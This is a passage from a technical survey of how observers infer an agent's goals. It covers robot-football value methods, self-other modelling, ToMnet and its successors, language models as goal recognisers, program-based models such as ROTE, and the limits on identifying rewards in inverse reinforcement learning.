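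Noma and colleagues reduced each value to high or low, which leaves 2⁹ = 512 possible situations. Learning levelled off after about 900 trials. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues' players, which learned a similar task directly from sensor data, needed about 30,000 trials to reach a similar success rate. When Noma and colleagues' trained passer always took the option it rated best, the team scored in 55% of trials, compared with 2% when it chose at random.

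The comparison of learning times overstates the new system's advantage. The 900 trials don't include learning the nine value functions, which the passer had from the start, and the designers had also programmed the basic actions. Most of the saving probably comes from this preparation and the small number of situations. But the estimates for teammates did help. When the group removed them in a further test, the success rate during training settled at about 21% instead of about 30%.

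This system needed a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene to work out what a teammate's camera would show, so the claim that shared values make it unnecessary to convert between viewpoints doesn't hold for every version of the approach. The passer also already knows that its teammates want to score, so it only estimates how close they are to scoring and doesn't infer their intentions.

Shimada, Takahashi and Asada (2010), in *Efficient Behavior Learning by Utilizing Estimated State Value of Self and Teammates*, gave the passer a sensible strategy to start from. It rates its own shot by its value, and a pass to teammate j by

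value of the pass to j + w × value of a shot by j

where w is a weight that discounts the later shot. The passer again uses its own shooting values for its teammates. It then takes the option with the highest rating. In principle, the formula could look ahead through several passes, but the experiment stopped at one to limit the computation.

This passer did much better than Noma and colleagues' version from early in training, but then hardly improved. Shimada and colleagues suggest that the starting strategy was already too good for learning to add much. Their results come from simulation, and they planned to test real robots later.

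### Self-other modelling

An observer can also use its own policy, by asking which goal would have made the observer act as the actor did. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built this method, which they call self-other modelling, into agents that play two-player games without knowing each other's goals.

Each agent has a neural network that takes three inputs: the state of the game, the goal of the player whose move it is, and the goal of the other player. It outputs a probability for each possible action. To choose its own move, the agent enters its own goal first and its current guess about the other player's goal second. To interpret the other player's move, it puts itself in that player's position and swaps the two goals. It then looks for the goal z that makes the observed action most probable:

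maximise log π(observed action | other's position, z, own goal)

The agent's guess about the other player's goal starts out giving equal weight to every goal. After each move by the other player, the agent makes about ten small corrections to the guess, each in the direction that makes the observed action more probable. The agent updates its network by reinforcement learning only after the game ends. The method needs no separate network for the other player.

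On the grid, an observer whose own policy follows the softmax rule would use the same likelihoods as in inverse planning, and its guess would shift towards B. The likelihoods come from a policy the observer learned by practice, so it doesn't need to run a planner for each goal. But the method searches for the best-fitting goal rather than calculating a proper posterior, so the weights in the guess are not reliable probabilities.

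The swap is also inconsistent. The agent enters its own true goal where the other player would have only a guess. It therefore models a player who already knows the agent's goal, which is usually false early in the game.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method on three games:

- **Coins.** Two players on an 8 by 8 grid each have a secret colour. Both gain from collecting coins in either player's colour and lose from collecting coins in a third colour.
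- **Recipes.** Each player needs three items for a secret recipe, and there are enough items for only one of them to finish.
- **Doors.** There are five doors, each with a goal behind it, and a door stays open only while someone stands on its switch. One player has to work out which door the other wants and hold it open. Both get a reward when either player reaches its own goal.

"Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compares self-other modelling with three alternatives. The first has no model of the other player. The second uses one network both to choose its own actions and to predict the other player's next action. The third makes those predictions with a separate network, adapted from work by He and colleagues. Another agent is given the other player's true goal, to show how much knowing it could improve performance.

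In the coin game, agents using self-other modelling earned more than agents using any of the three alternatives. They collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the harmful colour, while the other agents collected about equal numbers of each. Two of the alternatives could predict about half of the partner's actions, but this was evidently not enough for agents to work out how to help.

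In the recipe game, the self-other model won about 75 to 80% of games against the alternatives, which won 15 to 20%, but it lost clearly to the agent that knew the true goal. Its lead was smaller in the door game. In that game, an agent can use its own policy to understand its partner only after it has learned both roles, and it usually needs more moves to identify the goal.

Across the three games, the agents identified the other player's goal about 60 to 80% of the time. Raileanu and colleagues counted an inference as correct only if it stayed right until the end of the game. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the correct inferences came within the first five steps. The figures are hard to compare between games because the number of plausible goals differs. The door game has five goals, while in the recipe game only two of the other three recipes share an item with the agent's own.

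The method takes longer to train than the alternatives because the agent has to work backwards through its network after every move. Most of the benefit comes from the first few corrections. In the coin game, increasing the number of corrections per move from one to five improved performance by 6.9%, but increasing it from ten to twenty added less than 0.45%.

### When the actor is not like the observer

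The value method and self-other modelling both assume that the actor resembles the observer, and the experiments above suited this assumption. The Osaka robots were built to play the same game, and Raileanu and colleagues' players all learned from the same rewards. In the recipe game, the self-other model even started with the same kind of network and the same earlier training as one of its opponents.

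When the assumption is correct, the observer needs much less data, because its own practice replaces examples of the actor's behaviour. It can also capture habits that a model of rational planning would miss. Suppose both agents almost always walk along the bottom row until they are below their goal and then go up, with each alternative move having a probability of 1%. If the actor goes right and then up, the observer will be 98% sure that the actor wants C, because C is the only candidate goal for which the observer would normally turn at that point. The softmax calculation gave C only 54%, because it allows for many routes to B.

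The same observer will be just as confident when the actor has no such habit and is zigzagging towards B. If the actor then moves right again, the observer will consider A, B and C equally likely. But the observer itself would have made these three moves less than 1% of the time, whichever goal it had. An actor that shared its habits would follow them for three moves about 91% of the time. An observer that also checks how well its best guess fits the moves could therefore notice that the actor doesn't share its habits.

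The value method handles habits better because every efficient route to B raises the value for B. It can still fail when the actor and observer have different abilities. Suppose there is a kerb between (1,0) and (2,0) that the observer can climb but an actor on wheels can't, so the actor has to go around it to reach A.

| Actor's position | Value for A, by the observer's abilities | Value for A, by the actor's abilities |
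|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| (1,0) | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| (1,1) | 0.66 | 0.66 |

For the actor, moving right and then up is an efficient start towards A. The observer sees the value fall at the second step and wrongly rules A out. With the correct values, it would see that A and B were both still possible. In football, a passer that can score from long range will likewise overrate a teammate with a weaker kick. The Osaka group later applied state values to imitation in Tamura, Takahashi and Asada's *Observed Body Clustering for Imitation Based on Value System* (2010), which includes a method for clustering what the robot sees of another's body.

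Differences in the agents' preferences cause similar mistakes. If the bottom row has mud instead of the kerb, an observer that doesn't mind mud will misread an actor that walks around it. More practice won't correct this, because the observer's values are accurate for its own preferences. The observer would have to estimate how much the actor dislikes mud, which is the problem inverse reinforcement learning addresses.

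Like an observer with too few modules, a robot that has practised only attacking will misread a defender. The door game suggests that practising the other agent's role as well as one's own can partly fix this. This works when the observer can take on that role and is rewarded for doing it well, but a robot can't practise being a person.

Raileanu and colleagues describe using one's own policy as a first approximation. They planned to study agents with different actions, rewards and roles, and to model departures from the assumption that the other player is like oneself. An observer could start by assuming that the actor shares its policy, then correct that assumption as evidence accumulates. The more the observer and actor differ, the more examples of the actor's behaviour the observer would need, which reduces the main advantage of the approach.

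## Training a general recogniser on many agents

An observer doesn't have to resemble the actor if it has watched many other agents. Suppose it has records of thousands of walks on the grid, each with its destination. When a new actor moves right and then up, the observer can check where earlier walks that began this way ended. It needs no planner or skills of its own, because the records already reflect how people walk.

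The answer depends on which walkers were recorded, however. Suppose half the recorded walkers were going to A and half to B. Of those going to B, 90% followed the bottom row until they were below their goal, and 10% alternated between moving right and moving up. Everyone made each possible wrong move 1% of the time. Of the walks that began with right and then up, 91% would have ended at B. If all the walkers had followed the row, the move up would have been an accident whatever their goal, and the observer would consider A and B equally likely. To correct this, the recordings need to include only a small minority of walkers who alternate.

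In larger environments, two paths are rarely the same, so looking up exact matches in the records doesn't work. Researchers instead train neural networks to generalise from them.

### Three networks in one observer

The starting point for this work is a system called ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained to predict the behaviour of agents it had never met. It has three parts:

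- The character network converts each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum describes what the agent is generally like.
- The mental-state network combines this description with the current episode so far, and produces a second list that describes what the agent is doing now.
- The prediction network takes both descriptions and the current state. It outputs a probability for each next action, the probability that the agent will take each object, and how often the agent is likely to visit each position.

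The three networks are trained together on many agents to reduce prediction errors. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the trained weights, which capture what the agents have in common, to a prior, and the description of one agent to a posterior. Most of the computation happens during training. Afterwards, the observer needs only a quick pass through the networks, whereas inverse planning would have to solve a planning problem for each goal.

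The tests used grids of 11 by 11 cells with randomly placed walls and four objects. In the experiment on goals, most agents received a small penalty for each move and planned the best route to the object they preferred. Given one episode of an agent's behaviour, ToMnet made plausible predictions of its next move and its eventual choice in a new maze. The researchers then made the penalty very large for 20% of the agents, so that these generally took the nearest object. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, ToMnet predicted that it would do so again. If it had taken the nearest one, ToMnet's prediction reflected the possibility that the agent was only saving effort.

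A harder test used agents that were neural networks. Some could not see the maze, some saw only the nearby cells and had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on another 120. It inferred each agent's kind from its past behaviour and predicted, for example, that a blind agent would continue until it hit a wall. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left.

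ToMnet could also predict mistakes caused by false beliefs. In one test, an agent saw its preferred object and then walked to another location, and the objects sometimes swapped places while out of its sight. ToMnet's input showed the swap, but it still predicted that the agent would return to the object's old position, even when its training had included no such swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this to training on the behaviour of competent agents with limited sight, which they consider sufficient, rather than to the network's design.

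### Separate estimates of desires and beliefs

ToMnet's descriptions are lists of numbers without fixed meanings, so nobody can use them to predict what an actor would do if it thought the library was closed. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes two successors, Trait-ToM and ToMnet-G, that keep the three-part design. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the intermediate results explicit meanings.

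The simulated pedestrians move between 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of places that it believes are open. All the places are open, but in most simulations the pedestrian wrongly believes that three to five are closed. For each trip, it picks a category, then a place in that category that it believes is open, and takes a route close to the shortest.

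The observer sees ten earlier trips by the same pedestrian, five recent ones, and the current path so far. It then makes three estimates:

1. From the earlier trips, it estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place.
2. From the earlier and recent trips together, it estimates which places the pedestrian believes are open. Someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it has closed.
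3. From these two estimates and the current path, it predicts the destination.

The last step has no direct access to the previous trips, a restriction Doering and colleagues call a bottleneck. This restriction lets a researcher change an estimated belief or preference and see how the prediction changes. Training requires the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs, which are available in a simulation but not in records of real people's movements.

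Doering and colleagues trained the observer on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians. They then tested it on 480 further trips by the same pedestrians and 480 by new ones, whose preferences they drew independently. The table shows how often the observer's first choice of destination was correct, averaged over three training runs. Random guessing would be correct about 4% of the time.

| Share of path seen | Path only, known agents | Structured model, known agents | Path only, new agents | Structured model, new agents |
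|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 13.9% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 24.1% | 16.7% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 28.0% | 36.3% | 26.5% | 36.1% |
| 70% | 36.4% | 45.5% | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| 90% | 51.5% | 58.5% | 50.6% | 60.4% |
| 100% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 45.7% | 56.9% |

Accuracy falls at the very end, when the pedestrian has arrived. Doering and colleagues attribute this to the network averaging over all the steps of the path, which gives the final position little weight, and to the lack of any marker that the trip has finished. The averaging explains why arrival adds little information, but not why accuracy should fall. The missing marker may matter more, because a pedestrian who has reached one place looks the same as one passing it on the way to another. On the grid, an actor standing on A could be halfway to B, and only the fact that it has stopped would show that A was its goal.

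The researchers also built a Bayesian observer that counts past visits and assumes that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. Its accuracy with known pedestrians rises from 68% at nine tenths of the path to 93% at the end, so the path contains the information that the network misses. Halfway along, the network is slightly more accurate than the Bayesian observer with known pedestrians (36% against 35%) but less accurate with new ones (36% against 40%). The Bayesian observer benefits from an assumption about routes that is correct in this simulation but might not be for real pedestrians.

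It is unclear whether the bottleneck itself improves accuracy. In the main experiment, a network with the same inputs and training labels but no bottleneck reached 32% halfway and 48% at the end. In another comparison, with five training runs each, that network averaged 25%, against 20% for the network with the bottleneck. When the researchers made false beliefs more common, the two were about equal.

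The bottleneck makes the model editable, but editing preferences works much better than editing beliefs. When the researchers replaced a known pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for a single category, the probability of destinations in that category rose by about 34 percentage points. When they marked the pedestrian's true destination as closed, its probability fell by only 1.5 points. It should have fallen to zero, because a pedestrian in the simulation never goes to a place it believes is closed. The belief estimates were also poor. They were correct for 76% of places, while assuming that pedestrians believe every place is open would have been correct for about 86%, though that assumption would never identify a false belief. Removing beliefs from the model hardly changed its accuracy, probably because so few places were closed.

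### The habits of the training population

The main objection to trained recognisers is that they learn the habits of the agents in their training data and fail on others. In one of the first ToMnet experiments, Rabinowitz and colleagues created several populations of agents that moved at random, some strongly favouring one direction and others much less predictable. A network trained on one population made worse predictions about another. Training on a mixture of populations solved the problem for those populations, as including the few zigzaggers did in the grid example.

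The 120 agents in ToMnet's later test were new individuals, but they belonged to the same three kinds as the training agents. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, object that testing on the training distribution makes it hard to tell how abstract the network's knowledge is. Their benchmark uses situations from research on infants. In one task, the observer watches eight short scenes in which an agent always goes to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places. An observer that understands preferences should be more surprised if the agent goes to the old place than if it follows the object. Other tasks test whether the observer expects a different agent to share the preference, and whether it expects an agent to fetch a key only when a barrier is in the way.

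To pass the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a model has to combine what it learned from different kinds of training scene. The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not show the expectations that infants do. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) returned to an explicit Bayesian model for the same tasks.

Doering and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their network was about as accurate with new pedestrians as with known ones. But the new pedestrians walked between the same 24 places and chose their destinations by the same rules. The network has one output for each place, so it would need a different output stage to handle an unfamiliar set of places.

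Other researchers have tried to make new goals easy to add. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, train a network to place paths that lead to the same goal close together in an abstract space, and paths to different goals far apart. To add a goal, the observer needs only one example of a path that leads there, which it compares with new paths. Because one example shows only one way of reaching the goal, the method depends on the network having learned which differences between paths to ignore. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, learn policies from interaction data and use them to assess the candidate goals, which also works in continuous environments. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a broader problem in which the observer adapts first to a new environment and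 then to new goals within it.

Training on examples does not always avoid assumptions about rationality. Amado and colleagues point out that methods which learn from recorded plans usually assume that the plans are optimal, or at least rational. If so, the assumption is harder to notice because it is in the observer's data instead of its equations.

### Language models as observers

Large language models are trained on descriptions of far more people and plans than any grid-world data set contains. Many tests of their ability to infer mental states use written stories, which can include explicit statements of what a character saw or wanted. A list of actions is a stricter test, because the model must infer what the actions achieve.

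*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* gave four models this task without any examples. Each prompt contained a formal description of the possible actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals, and some of the actor's actions in order. The model had to score each goal, return the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain its answer. The problems involved stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries by truck, and robots moving containers at a dock, and had 14 or 15 candidate goals on average.

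The comparison method uses landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the observer has seen. The table shows how often the true goal was among the goals returned.

| Observer | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
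| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead at 10% is partly due to returning more goals. The landmark method returned 1.3 goals per problem, while GPT-OSS-20B returned almost five. Picking that many at random would have included the true goal roughly 40% of the time. On a measure that divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned, the landmark method led by 39% to 28%. When the observers saw every action, GPT-OSS-20B led on this measure by 94% to 89%.

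GPT-4o hardly benefited from more evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. Qwen often returned nothing. GPT-5.4, the strongest OpenAI model at the time of the tests, sometimes settled on one goal too early or lost track of where the blocks were.

The models' ranking may reflect how much they worked through each problem more than what they knew. GPT-OSS-20B is a small model that anyone can download, but it generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. GPT-OSS-20B usually worked out what the observed actions had changed and compared the result with each goal. This is all the task requires when the observer sees the complete plan, and an ordinary simulator can do it without error. The strategy is riskier when actions are missing, because GPT-OSS-20B sometimes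 mistook an intermediate arrangement of blocks for the final one. The prompt had not told the models that some actions might be missing.

These results don't show what newer models can do, or whether the tested models would perform well on unfamiliar tasks. The problems are standard ones with meaningful names, and the researchers leave a version with disguised names to later work. In related planning tests, disguising the names has sharply reduced language models' performance.

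A language model can also replace the planner in inverse planning, as one does for a robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026).

### Inferring goals from a camera

Outside planning problems, the observer rarely gets a neat list of actions. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) uses recordings from wearable devices such as smart glasses to test models that process both images and text. The models must infer what the wearer would want an assistant to help with. The data set contains 3,477 recordings by 348 people, 29 hours in all, and gives the true goal for each recording. Besides video and sound, it includes information from the wearer's apps and from earlier recordings.

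When the models had to describe the goal in their own words, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. Larger models did much better than smaller ones, and irrelevant information hurt performance little. In a multiple-choice version reported in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model chose correctly 84% of the time and people 93%. The two scores measure different things, but they suggest that the task is much easier with a list of candidates. Both results date from 2025, so current models may do better.

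### Writing an actor's behaviour as a program

A language model can also describe behaviour as a computer program. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts. To predict what someone will do at a crossing, it is enough to know that they wait for the green light and then walk. Their system, ROTE, does not infer a destination or a reward function. A language model reads what the actor has done so far and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it. Bayes' rule then weights the programs:

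P(program | actions) ∝ P(program) × Π P(action | situation, program)

The product runs over all observed actions. Each program predicts one action in each situation. ROTE gives that action probability 1 − ε and divides the small remainder ε equally among the other actions, so a single wrong prediction does not eliminate a program. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the most probable programs and takes a weighted average of their predictions.

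On the grid, with ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, a program that walks along the row to A gives a move right and then a move up a probability of 0.9 × 0.033, or 0.03. A program that alternates between right and up gives them 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the priors are equal, the alternating program is therefore 27 times as likely as the other.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with movable blocks, where the actors followed ten handwritten scripts, such as patrolling or collecting all the green blocks. They compared ROTE with a trained network similar to ToMnet, with AutoToM, and with a language model that predicted the next action directly. ROTE was the most accurate, although it used a fairly small language model. ROTE was also the most accurate in a household simulator where language models controlled the actors.

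Ten people then acted out the same ten scripts, and another 25 people tried to predict what they would do next. ROTE predicted the actors' next moves about as well as the human observers did. That is good evidence that programs can capture routines despite human variation, but the actors were following instructions that a short program can express. Even so, the observers did better than ROTE on some scripts, including one in which the actor moved all the pink blocks to a corner. People acting on their own initiative may be harder to describe with a program.

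In the test most relevant to the objection about training populations, ROTE observed an actor for 20 steps, then predicted its next ten moves in a different grid without revising its programs. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still more accurate than the other methods. A rule such as "patrol anticlockwise" still applies when the walls have moved, whereas a network may have learned to associate the behaviour with one layout. Once the programs exist, running them also takes far less time than asking a language model for each new prediction.

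Programs can represent mistakes too. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), a language model receives a program that solves a grid puzzle and a wrong answer from a person or another model, then looks for a few changes that would make the program produce the same wrong answer. This method resembles the tutoring programs that Demiris describes, except that nobody has to write the faulty rules beforehand.

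Jha and colleagues say that ROTE predicts only actions, not goals or beliefs. A program may contain a goal, but it doesn't have to. On the grid, "alternate between right and up until you reach B" and "alternate between right and up" predict the same eight moves from the start to B. An observer that only has to predict those moves doesn't need to choose between the two programs. It would have to choose if B moved, but the eight moves wouldn't show which program was right.

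## Does behaviour determine the goal?

If an actor alternates between moving right and up, an observer could find out whether it wants B or is just following that rule by starting it at (4,0). An actor that wants B would go straight up from there, while one that follows the rule would soon turn right. Better observations can remove this kind of ambiguity, but other kinds remain even if the observer knows exactly what the actor would do in every situation.

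### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Even if the actor never makes a mistake and the observer knows its complete policy, many reward functions fit its behaviour. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, including the actor's. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how policies rank. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step doesn't change the ranking either if the steps never end, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. If the rewards stop at the goal, however, the constant can change which policy is best. On the grid, adding 2 to the reward of −1 per step would give the actor a reward of 1 for every step before it arrived, so it would do best never to arrive.

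A much larger family comes from potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999 as a way to speed up learning with extra rewards for progress. Choose any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms have the discounted sum

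[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (With γ = 1, as on the grid, this also requires a potential of zero at the goal.) The total changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every action. The best action in each state is still the best. The softmax probabilities don't change either, since they depend only on differences in value between actions. Watching the actor's mistakes therefore doesn't remove this ambiguity.

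For an actor heading for B, let Φ be minus the number of steps left. A step towards B then has a reward of −1 + 1 = 0, and a step away has a reward of −1 − 1 = −2. The original rewards describe an actor that wants to arrive and dislikes walking, while the new ones describe an actor that doesn't mind walking and dislikes only moving away from B. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour on the grid. The predictions also match if someone builds a wall, as long as the observer bases the new rewards on where each move ends.

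They can disagree if the observer attaches the rewards to the actions instead. Suppose a moving walkway now carries anyone who steps right from (1,0) back to (0,0). An actor that wants B would avoid it. But if the observer has recorded "moving right from (1,0)" as carrying no penalty, it will predict that the actor is just as willing to go round in circles. This is why the adversarial method of Fu, Luo and Levine is designed to separate the reward for a state from the value of being well placed.

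### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function that fits the observations, given an assumption about how the actor chooses. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the sets for different assumptions. J(r) is again the actor's average total reward under r, and J*(r) is the best possible. If the actor is optimal, the set contains every r with J(r) = J*(r). If the actor may fall short of the best by up to t, the set contains every r with J(r) ≥ J*(r) − t. If the actor follows the maximum entropy model, the set contains every r under which the model reproduces the observed policy exactly.

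These assumptions lead to different answers in the mud example, where the actor takes the dry route on three trips out of four and each step carries a penalty of 1.

| Assumption about the actor | Extra penalties for mud that fit |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | Exactly 1 |
| Maximum entropy model with β = 1 | About 1.55 |
| Loses at most 0.5 per trip on average | Anything from 0.67 to 2 |

A stricter assumption gives a smaller set, but the actor's real penalty is in the set only if the assumption is true. If the cost of a step, c, is also unknown, the single values become lines and the range becomes a band from c − 0.33 to c + 1.

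Each new observation gives another feasible set of rewards, and only rewards in every set remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli allow many kinds of evidence, including someone's statement that one path is better than another.

### Several environments, several actors

Watching the same actor in other environments is the most direct way to narrow the set of possible goals. According to Amin and Singh, an observer that sees optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics can determine the reward up to its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects the actor's preferences. But no observer can watch an actor in every possible environment, and few actors behave optimally.

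If the actor follows the maximum entropy model and the observer knows β, two environments can be enough. In that model, the logarithm of an action's probability, divided by β, equals the action's value minus the value of the state. (Here the value of a state also counts the actor's future randomness.) Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)/β + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Any choice of V gives a reward function that fits, which is the shaping ambiguity again. A grid of 25 cells with four actions has 100 unknown rewards and 25 unknown values, but only 100 equations. A second environment with the same rewards and different dynamics adds 100 equations and 25 unknowns.

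Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that observing an agent in two environments determines its rewards up to a constant, if the environments differ enough. Observing it under two different discount factors can do the same. The mud example was a simple case, in which lengthening the dry route let the observer work out the penalty for a step separately from the penalty for mud.

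The equations allow a different individual in each environment. An observer can use several actors, usually called experts in this literature, if they share a reward function but face different dynamics or look different distances ahead. In 2022, Paul Rolland and colleagues gave a test for whether a group of experts is varied enough.

The assumption of a shared reward is often doubtful, and an observer may not notice when it is false. Suppose a second walker takes the dry route on only one trip in four. Under the maximum entropy model with β = 1, the penalty for mud is 1.55 for one walker and 0.45 for the other. No single value fits both, so the observer learns that their preferences differ. An observer that assumes only that each walker loses at most 0.5 per trip gets ranges of 0.67 to 2 and 0 to 1.33. It may conclude that the walkers share a penalty between 0.67 and 1.33, where the ranges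 overlap, even though neither walker's penalty is in that range.

### Wanting B, or failing to avoid it

So far the observer has known how the actor turns its wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the observer can learn without that knowledge. They describe an actor by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the actor's skills, biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and wants to recover both R and p.

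Any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that policy anyway. Some of the alternatives are very different from the truth. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An actor that wants to reach B and plans well behaves exactly like an actor that wants to avoid B and always chooses the worst action for that goal. Observing them in more environments doesn't distinguish them, since they make the same move in every one.

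It is tempting to reply that the second explanation is absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They argue that simplicity fails to pick out the right explanation, in three steps:

1. A planner and its reward function together determine the policy. A program that describes them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
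2. Some worthless explanations are almost that short. For example, the actor may have no preferences and simply follow its policy, or it may get a reward of 1 for whatever it happens to do. Both need only the policy and a few extra lines of code.
3. Reversing both the planner and the rewards also takes only a few extra lines, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally complex.

For people, the sensible explanation is conjectured to be longer than the worthless ones, because it has to contain every bias in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include that difference. The conjecture is supported by examples rather than a proof.

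The proofs cover only languages that can express simple operations briefly, because in a suitably contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest of all. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves an explanation's probability, so even a short reversal should count against it, but which version needs the reversal depends on the language. Code that minimises a penalty is as short as code that maximises a reward, and its length doesn't show which outcome the actor regards as good.

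Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with the actor's behaviour.

Yet people infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. In a Bayesian calculation, such an assumption is part of the prior. If the observer starts out believing that a competent actor seeking B is a thousand times as likely as an incompetent one avoiding it, watching won't change that ratio, because both explain every move equally well.

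That is a serious limit in principle, but for most actors it is easy to defend a prior that they don't systematically defeat their own goals. An animal that reliably did the opposite of what it needed would not survive. It is harder to choose between plausible explanations, such as whether someone who keeps missing the gym is lazy or doesn't really want to go. People's shared assumptions help less there. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational. Asking the actor doesn't fully solve the problem either, since people's accounts of their own values vary with details such as the order of the questions.

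### How rational is the actor?

The rationality parameter β raises a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the actor on the grid has moved right and then up, and A and B were equally probable at the start.

| Assumed β | Meaning | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Prefers worse moves | 0.21 |
| 0 | Moves at random | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Often careless | 0.62 |
| 1 | Sometimes careless | 0.74 |
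| 2 | Rarely careless | 0.94 |

B is the more probable goal for any positive β, so an observer can guess the goal without knowing β precisely. It needs a more precise value to decide whether to act on that guess. For example, an observer that should help only when it is at least 90% sure will help at β = 2 but wait at β = 1. A negative β reverses the ranking. The formula also reproduces Armstrong and Mindermann's argument exactly, because reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

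The observer could try to infer β along with the goal. If β is equally likely beforehand to be 0.5, 1 or 2, the two moves barely change those probabilities, to 29%, 36% and 35%, and the probability of B is 0.77. A longer record would reveal more about β if the observer knows the size of the rewards. Otherwise, it can't distinguish an actor that cares a lot and chooses carelessly from one that cares little and chooses carefully.

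#### When the model of mistakes is slightly wrong

Even a well-estimated β is little use if the actor's mistakes differ from the kind the model assumes. Suppose an actor hates mud, with an extra penalty of 10 for each muddy step, but on a quarter of its trips it forgets about the mud until it is too late. It takes the dry route three times in four, as before, so an observer using the maximum entropy model still infers an extra penalty of 1.55. Seeing more trips would only make the observer more confident in this wrong answer. If the dry route then grows to 8 steps, the observer will predict that the actor takes it 29% of the time, but the actor will still take it 75% of the time. The failed prediction would at least show that something is wrong with the model.

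A very small error in the model can also matter. If an actor chooses by the softmax rule and takes the dry route 9,999 times in 10,000, the formula gives an extra penalty of about 5.6. If the actor also slips into the mud by accident on about one trip in a hundred, the estimate falls to about 3.3, because the formula uses the logarithm of the odds, which is very sensitive to rare actions.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, 2022) proves that small biases in behaviour, if chosen to do the most harm, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2024) is more pessimistic. It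 analyses several standard models of choice and finds that very mild errors can badly distort the inferred reward.

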